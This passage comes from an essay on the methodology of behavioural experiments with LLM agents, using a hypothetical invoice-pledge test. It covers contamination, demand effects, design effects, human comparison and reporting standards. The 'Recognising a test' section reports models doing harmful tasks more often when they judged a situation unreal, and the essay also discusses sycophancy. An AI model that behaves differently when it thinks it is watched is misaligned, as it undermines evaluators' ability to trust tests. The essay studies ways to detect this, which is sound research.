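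A pattern can also persist because of something in the setting that the tester never varied. For example, a provider may add hidden instructions to every prompt, and an instruction to be agreeable would affect both the treasurer and landlord cases.

Post-training is also difficult to classify. Zhang, Zhang and Sun place training on human feedback mainly in the modulation layer, because it shapes how the model's capacities appear in its answers. But this training changes the weights, so the habits it produces can persist across roles, prompts and goals. By the rule, such a habit would belong to the foundational layer. For a designer, the more practical question is whether a new prompt would fix the problem or the developer would have to retrain the model.

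An effect that vanishes may be weak rather than absent. If agents stop honouring pledges when told to maximise profit, they may have had no commitment, or the instruction may have outweighed the commitment they had. People also break promises when the gain is large enough. The tester can lower the amount at stake step by step and see whether the agent's own pledge starts to affect its choices again.

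### Experiments the model has read about

A language model may reproduce a human result because the result is in its training data. Most participants in a psychology experiment don't know what it usually finds, but a model's training data may include the original article, along with textbooks and student essays about it. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 models on four psychological questionnaires and found that the models could recall the questions, apply the scoring rules and adjust their answers to reach a particular score.

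Bose's design helps to detect this. The prompt either names the experiment or presents it as a routine task, and the task uses either the textbook material or invented material with the same structure. In a framing experiment, people prefer a guaranteed outcome to a gamble about 50 percentage points more often when the options are described in lives saved rather than lives lost. For gpt-oss-120B, the gap on the textbook material was 2 points when the prompt presented a routine task and 62 points when it named the experiment. A tester who had used only the named version would have reported a human-like bias.

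Testing the model on invented material then shows whether its behaviour depends on the famous version of the experiment. When Bose named the Asch experiment and told one of the Llama models to be warm and cooperative, the model conformed 46 per cent of the time on the textbook lines and 4 per cent on invented symbols, which looks like recall. But naming the framing experiment had a larger effect with an invented scenario, 79 points, and remembering the textbook figures cannot explain it. The model may have learned more generally what framing experiments find. The method is more reliable than these figures, because Bose ran four of the five main experiments on a single model and used only one scenario for each version.

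Some social effects appear even when no experiment is named. The agents in the debates described earlier gave way to their peers without any mention of Asch.

For the pledge experiment, the tester should avoid the amounts and wording of the published trust games, invent the goods and firms, and present the task as ordinary purchasing. Rewording a known task is not enough. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), which examined a popular test of knowledge, concludes that paraphrasing counters memorised wording, but that only new material can reveal knowledge the model has absorbed from many scattered texts. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) points out that even a minor variation on a familiar task might count as contamination.

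Using invented firms can rule out recall of a particular experiment, but a model will still have met the idea that one should keep a promise throughout human writing. Children also learn this partly from stories, so learning it from text is not necessarily cheating. A test for the marketplace should check whether the lesson still affects the agent's choice when breaking the promise is profitable.

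### Guessing what the tester wants

A demand effect occurs when subjects change their behaviour because they guess what the experimenter wants to see. Human subjects show such effects, and sycophancy could make them stronger in models. When a prompt asks for a pledge and then presents an invoice, the behaviour the experimenter wants is easy to guess. Cherep, Maes and Singh suggest that sycophancy may have caused the nudge effects they found, though they did not test this.

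The tester can measure how much of an effect comes from the agent guessing what the tester wants by giving opposite hints. In half the prompts, the tester mentions that the marketplace expects pledges to increase payments, and in the other half, that it expects them to make no difference. If the pledge adds 32 points with the favourable hint and 27 with the unfavourable one, guessing explains little of the effect, but if the figures are 45 and −5, it could explain all of it.

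Opposite hints also help to separate sycophancy from obedience, because a remark about what the marketplace expects is not an instruction, though a model may treat it as one. The hints are blunter than anything in a normal prompt, so they may exaggerate the problem. If neither hint changes the pledge effect, the agent may have ignored them, which the tester should check by asking separate copies of the agent what the marketplace expects.

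### Recognising a test

An agent may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested, even if it doesn't know what the tester hopes to find. Bose cites earlier research in which models carried out harmful tasks up to twice as often when they recognised that the situation wasn't real. In the pledge experiment, this recognition could distort the result in either direction, because an agent might pay to look trustworthy or keep the money because no real seller would lose it.

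A realistic task reduces the risk. The tester can place the invoice among dozens of routine jobs, with plausible documents and the usual tools, then ask separate copies of the agent how likely it is that they are in a test. The answers should be similar in every condition. If a public pledge board makes the task look artificial, the own-pledge and no-pledge conditions will differ in how suspicious the agents are as well as in content.

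An agent's answers about whether it is being tested are imperfect evidence, because the question may raise a suspicion that was not there before, and the agent may respond to signs of a test without mentioning them. The tester could also tell some agents that they are being tested. This would show the effect of the announcement, but an agent that works it out unaided may react differently.

The best protection is to run the experiment on real trades. The marketplace could choose at random which agents post pledges and then count the invoices they pay, so the agents would have no artificial situation to recognise. However, the marketplace would have to compensate sellers for unpaid invoices. It also couldn't easily try all ten combinations, since few of its customers would let it tell their agents to maximise profit regardless of the damage to their reputation.

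### Reasons that are not causes

An agent's stated reasons can be a poor guide to what caused its behaviour, as the debate experiments showed and as Matton and colleagues found in work that the position paper cites. An agent that writes "I gave my word, so I will pay" may be paying for some other reason. In the Asch task, gpt-oss-120B wrote that it was following the group's consensus although it knew the correct answer. This makes it unlikely that the model simply misread the lines, but it does not show why the model gave the group's answer.

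A stated reason is more useful as a hypothesis. When the agent cites its pledge, the tester removes the pledge and changes nothing else. If the agent still pays just as often and now writes that prompt payment is good business, the pledge probably wasn't what made it pay. If it pays less often, the stated reason has passed its first test, and the tester can use the clerk's pledge to check whether it mattered that the agent wrote the pledge, or only what the pledge said.

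Removing one reason for a behaviour can mislead a tester if another reason is enough to produce it. Suppose an agent pays a supplier both because it promised to and because paying keeps a good supplier, and either reason would be enough alone. Removing the promise would change nothing, even though the promise might have been enough to make the agent pay a supplier it would never deal with again. The tester has to remove both reasons and then restore them one at a time.

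### What measurements inside the model can add

When two explanations predict the same payments in every condition the tester can think of, measuring the model's internal activity can sometimes distinguish them. In the pledge experiment, researchers could compare the activity when the board lists the pledge under the agent's name and when it lists it under the clerk's name. If they found a pattern that tracked authorship, they could weaken it and see whether the agent's own pledge lost its advantage. They could also strengthen the pattern when the clerk had written the pledge. If the agent then paid as though the pledge were its own, the pattern would be part of the cause.

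The same method could help when an agent may have recognised that it is being tested. Researchers might find internal activity that distinguishes realistic tasks from obvious tests, weaken it and repeat the experiment. If the pledge still had an effect, that effect would be less likely to depend on the agent treating the task as a test. This check could be useful even if the agent never wrote anything about testing.

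Altering a pattern gives better evidence than finding one, but the change may also affect other things. An intervention meant to weaken the authorship pattern might make the model worse at reading the board in general, and payments could fall for that reason. Researchers therefore need controls here too, such as weakening an unrelated pattern by the same amount and checking that the agent can still report who wrote the pledge.

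A marketplace that rents its model usually can't take these measurements. The *AI Behavioral Science* agenda recommends repeating experiments on models whose weights are public, because researchers can fix the version and examine its internals. These experiments can reveal how a pledge affects the public model, but the rented model may work differently.

Researchers also need behavioural tests to interpret internal measurements. In their position paper, Cherep and colleagues treat the two as complementary: behavioural tests find patterns worth explaining, and internal studies investigate how the model produces them. When a feature becomes active after a pledge, researchers could justify calling it "commitment" only if changing it made agents keep their own promises more or less often, while leaving their response to rules and to other people's promises largely unchanged.

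## How far does a test on a few models reach?

Suppose the marketplace runs its pledge experiment a thousand times on the model behind its own buying agents, and the agents pay more often when the pledge is their own. The operators have learned something about that model, but other traders will bring agents built on other models, which may ignore their pledges. The MIT negotiation competition had the same limit, since all of its roughly 120,000 final-round negotiations ran on GPT-4o-mini.

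### Why a thousand runs are not a thousand subjects

A thousand runs of one model all come from a single set of weights, whereas a thousand people in a psychology study differ in upbringing and temperament. Lin (2025), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, warns against analysing a model's repeated answers as if they came from separate participants, because the results then look far more precise than they are. Repeated runs measure how often that model gives a particular answer, but not how much models differ.

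Results can vary between model families, meaning one company's line of models, such as Qwen or Claude. They can also vary between versions, the members of a family, each with a particular size and release date. Within a version, results can vary with the wording of the prompt, the scenario it describes, and the random choice of words in each run.

A human finding can appear in one version of a model and not in another. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) repeated nine human experiments with 11 models. A small Qwen model failed to reproduce six of the results, while a much larger one reproduced seven. The wording of the prompt can matter as much. Lin cites work by Oh and Demberg in which relabelling the options in moral dilemmas from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the GPT models' preferences. Bose found that one sentence giving the model a personality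 could erase, weaken or reverse a classic effect, depending on the effect.

Repetition is often the smallest source of variation in test results. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) attributed only 0.6 per cent of the variation among models' scores on reasoning tasks to repeated runs. Agents that act over several steps can vary more. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) ran 19 tasks ten times each and found that agents usually called the same tools in the same order but were less consistent in details such as search queries.

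### What extra runs and extra models buy

Statisticians measure the information lost through repetition by the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Kish's work on surveys in 1965. With m runs per model, it is

1 + (m − 1)r,

where r is the correlation among runs of one model, or equivalently the share of all the variation that lies between models. Batra and colleagues' formula for how many independent voters a team of agents is worth makes the same correction.

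With 10 models, 100 runs each and an r of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.3 = 30.7, so the 1,000 runs carry as much information as about 33 independent ones. The margin of error is about 5.5 (√30.7) times as wide as a tester would calculate by counting every run as a separate subject. The table shows the results for other designs with the same r.

| Models | Runs per model | Total runs | Equivalent independent runs |
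|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 27.0 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 32.6 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 33.3 |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 63.7 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 270.3 |

If the correlation between runs of the same model is 0.3, ten models can never provide more information than about 33 independent runs (10/0.3), however many times each model is run. Spreading 1,000 runs over 100 models instead of ten gives about eight times as much information.

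The value of r depends on the behaviour. In a memory experiment on six models, *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated r at 0.044 for ratings of relatedness and 0.491 for recognition accuracy. If a tester ran 10 models 100 times each, the 1,000 runs would be equivalent to 187 independent runs at the lower value and 20 at the higher one. Six models are too few to estimate r precisely, so a tester should try a range of values when planning an experiment.

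These calculations apply to an average across models, such as the share of invoices that agents pay. The pledge experiment also compares each model with itself, with and without the pledge, so a model's general readiness to pay cancels out. The remaining uncertainty depends on how much the pledge's effect differs between models. If k models each run m times in each condition, the standard error of the average effect, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is

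√(τ²/k + 2s²/(km)),

where τ is the standard deviation of the effect across models and s is that of single runs. Let τ be 15 percentage points and s be 50, as it is when agents pay about half the time. Ten models with 50 runs per condition give a standard error of 5.7 points. Ten times as many runs would reduce it only to 4.8, while four times as many models would reduce it to 2.9.

A company that will only ever use one model can ignore the differences between models, but it still needs many scenarios, because repeating the same ones adds little information. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, gave each model 225 short scenarios 30 times. The repeated answers were almost identical, so counting all 6,750 as independent would have made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that when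 models rated the same item ten times, the ten ratings were worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

All of this assumes that the tested models are a random sample of those the tester cares about. Ten models from three companies are not a random sample, because models from the same company share data and training methods. In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2025) advises treating results from fewer than about five models as a description of only those models. ContractSim and Batra and colleagues' debates each tested three models, so their percentages may not hold for a fourth.

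### Comparing agents with people

To find out whether agents keep pledges as people do, a tester needs people to do the same task, with the same instructions, invoices and stakes. The stakes are the hardest to match, because a person can spend a bonus and a model can't. One solution is to pay people a fixed fee to act as purchasing staff, who spend an employer's money as the agents do. Neither the people nor the agents then keep the money from an unpaid invoice, though a person may still care what the employer thinks of her.

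The comparison should also cover several versions of the task. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) found that models' ratings of 30 moral scenarios closely matched people's. When the researchers changed a few words in ways that altered the meaning, people's ratings changed but the models' ratings hardly did. A tester who used only the original wording would have missed this difference.

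Agreement on simple effects may not extend to more complicated ones. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) cites work by Cui and colleagues in which GPT-4 reproduced 73 to 81 per cent of published main effects but only 46 to 63 per cent of interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. The pledge experiment also tests for an interaction, between the pledge and the profit instruction.

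Payments are easier to compare than questionnaire scores. Some models answer "agree" both when asked if they are introverts and when asked if they are extroverts, so a score that means "sociable" in a person may mean little in a model. Lin advises against comparing average scores until tests have shown that the questions work the same way in people and models.

A small study can easily miss a large difference between agents and people, so finding no statistically significant difference does not show that the two behave alike. Researchers can use an equivalence test to check whether the difference is smaller than a margin they set in advance. The marketplace's operators might set that margin at 10 percentage points if a smaller gap in the pledge's effect would not change their design.

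If the pledge raises payment by 20 points among people and 26 among agents, the difference is 6 points. In a small study, the 90 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of differences compatible with the data, might run from −8 to 20. The interval includes zero, so the difference isn't significant, but it extends well past 10, so the tester cannot claim equivalence. In a larger study, the interval might run from 3 to 9. Agents would then differ from people, but by too little to matter to the operators.

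The tester has to choose the equivalence margin before seeing the confidence interval, because someone who has seen the interval can always choose a margin that contains it. The interval must also allow for the design effect, since runs of the same model are not independent. If the tester counts every run as a separate subject, the interval will be too narrow, and a test on three models may seem to establish that agents in general resemble people.

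### Using agents to learn about people

Some researchers want to know about people but can afford to test only a few. Broska, Howes and van Loon proposed the mixed-subjects design for this purpose in 2025, and Vaccaro and Curhan recommend such designs for research on negotiation. In its simplest form, a model predicts how each person in a large group would behave, and the researcher tests a small random sample of them. The estimate is

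average prediction for the whole group + average of (actual − predicted) in the sample.

A model might predict that 62 per cent of 10,000 shoppers would keep a promise. Suppose a researcher then tests 200 of them. If the model predicted 60 per cent for these 200 but only 50 per cent kept their promise, the correction is −10 points, so the estimate for the whole group is 52 per cent.

The better the model predicts individuals, the fewer people the researcher needs. If its predictions have a correlation of ρ with people's actual choices, and the researcher weights them optimally, n people can give an estimate as precise as one from at most n/(1 − ρ²) people without predictions. With a correlation of 0.5, the 200 shoppers can match the precision of up to 267. With a correlation of 0.2, they can match at most 208, however many predictions the researcher adds.

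A mixed-subjects design is meant to estimate how people behave. It treats the model's departures from human behaviour as errors to remove, but a company that plans to deploy agents needs to know about those departures. If the marketplace used this design, it would have a better estimate of how often people keep promises but still not know how often its agents do.

### When a finding goes out of date

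Many people distrust algorithms, even ones that outperform human experts. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, tested whether language models do too. In mid-2024 they had eight models rate, from 1 to 100, how much they would trust a human expert and an algorithm with each of 27 tasks, such as diagnosing a disease or recommending music. All eight rated the expert higher on average, by between 5.14 points (Claude 3 Sonnet) and 30.68 points (Llama 3 70B).

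In January 2026 they repeated the test with six newer models from the same three companies. Five showed no significant average difference in trust between the algorithm and the expert, and GPT-5 trusted the algorithm more. GPT-5's result alone is weak evidence (p = 0.04), since six independent tests have about a one in four chance of producing at least one such result by luck. But all six models rated the algorithm above the expert more often than the reverse. The statistical test for this pattern assumes that every rating is independent, but repeated ratings of the same tasks are not. The evidence that the preference reversed is therefore weaker than the evidence that the original preference disappeared.

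The older models' preference also depended on how the researchers asked. In another test in 2024, they showed each model ten past predictions by an expert and an algorithm, with the outcomes, and told it to bet $100 on either the expert or the algorithm. The expert was the better predictor in half the trials, but the models bet on the algorithm more often in all six tasks, including 69.9 per cent of the time when the task was to predict students' performance. Most models that had expressed more trust in experts therefore bet against them. The newer models picked the better predictor much more often.

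Bo and colleagues could not determine whether changes in training data, reasoning ability or something else caused the shift. Whatever the cause, a designer who read in 2024 that models share people's distrust of algorithms, and relied on that in 2026, would have expected the wrong behaviour, so the claim should have included a date and a list of the model versions it covered.

The marketplace also needed a plan for rerunning the test. *AI Behavioral Science* recommends repeating a fixed set of tests over time, because providers can change a model without notice. The marketplace could rerun the pledge experiment every month and whenever a major trader switches models. It should run the old and new versions side by side while both are available. Bo and colleagues had to use another model in one of their checks because Claude 3 Sonnet had been retired.

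A downloaded model whose weights never change can serve as a control. If its results change too, the cause is probably the harness or the scoring, not the providers' models. The operators should also keep some scenarios unpublished, since future models may train on the published ones. They should decide beforehand what result would make them act. For example, they could decide to stop relying on pledges if the effect falls below 10 points.

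### What a report should disclose

Lin and *AI Behavioral Science* both propose reporting standards. Applied to the pledge experiment, they would require roughly the following.

| Subject | What to disclose |
|---|---|
| Models | The provider, exact version, dates of the runs, and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is |
| Materials | Every prompt, the code, the raw replies, and any wordings that the tester tried and dropped |
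| Amount of data | The number of models, scenarios and runs, what the analysis counts as one subject, and the estimate of r |
| Variation | The results for each model and wording, as well as the average |
| People | Who took part, what they were paid and told, and the equivalence margin |
| Scope | The models, tasks and period to which the claim applies |

The tester should also publicly register the hypothesis, main comparison and analysis before the main runs. A tester can try dozens of wordings in an afternoon. If a pledge has no effect and someone tests 40 wordings independently at the usual 5 per cent threshold, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87 per cent. Registration makes such a search visible. Because wordings need some trial and error, Lin suggests registering the plan for developing the test first, then registering the final experiment before it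 begins. Testers can still report anything they notice later, as long as they label it exploratory.

Null results need publishing too. If 20 teams test a useless pledge, about one can be expected to find a significant effect by chance, and if only that team publishes, designers will copy a remedy that doesn't work. A null result is most useful when reported with its confidence interval. If the interval for the pledge's effect runs from −3 to 4 points, a designer can reasonably decide not to build the board. If it runs from −20 to 25, somebody needs to run a larger test.
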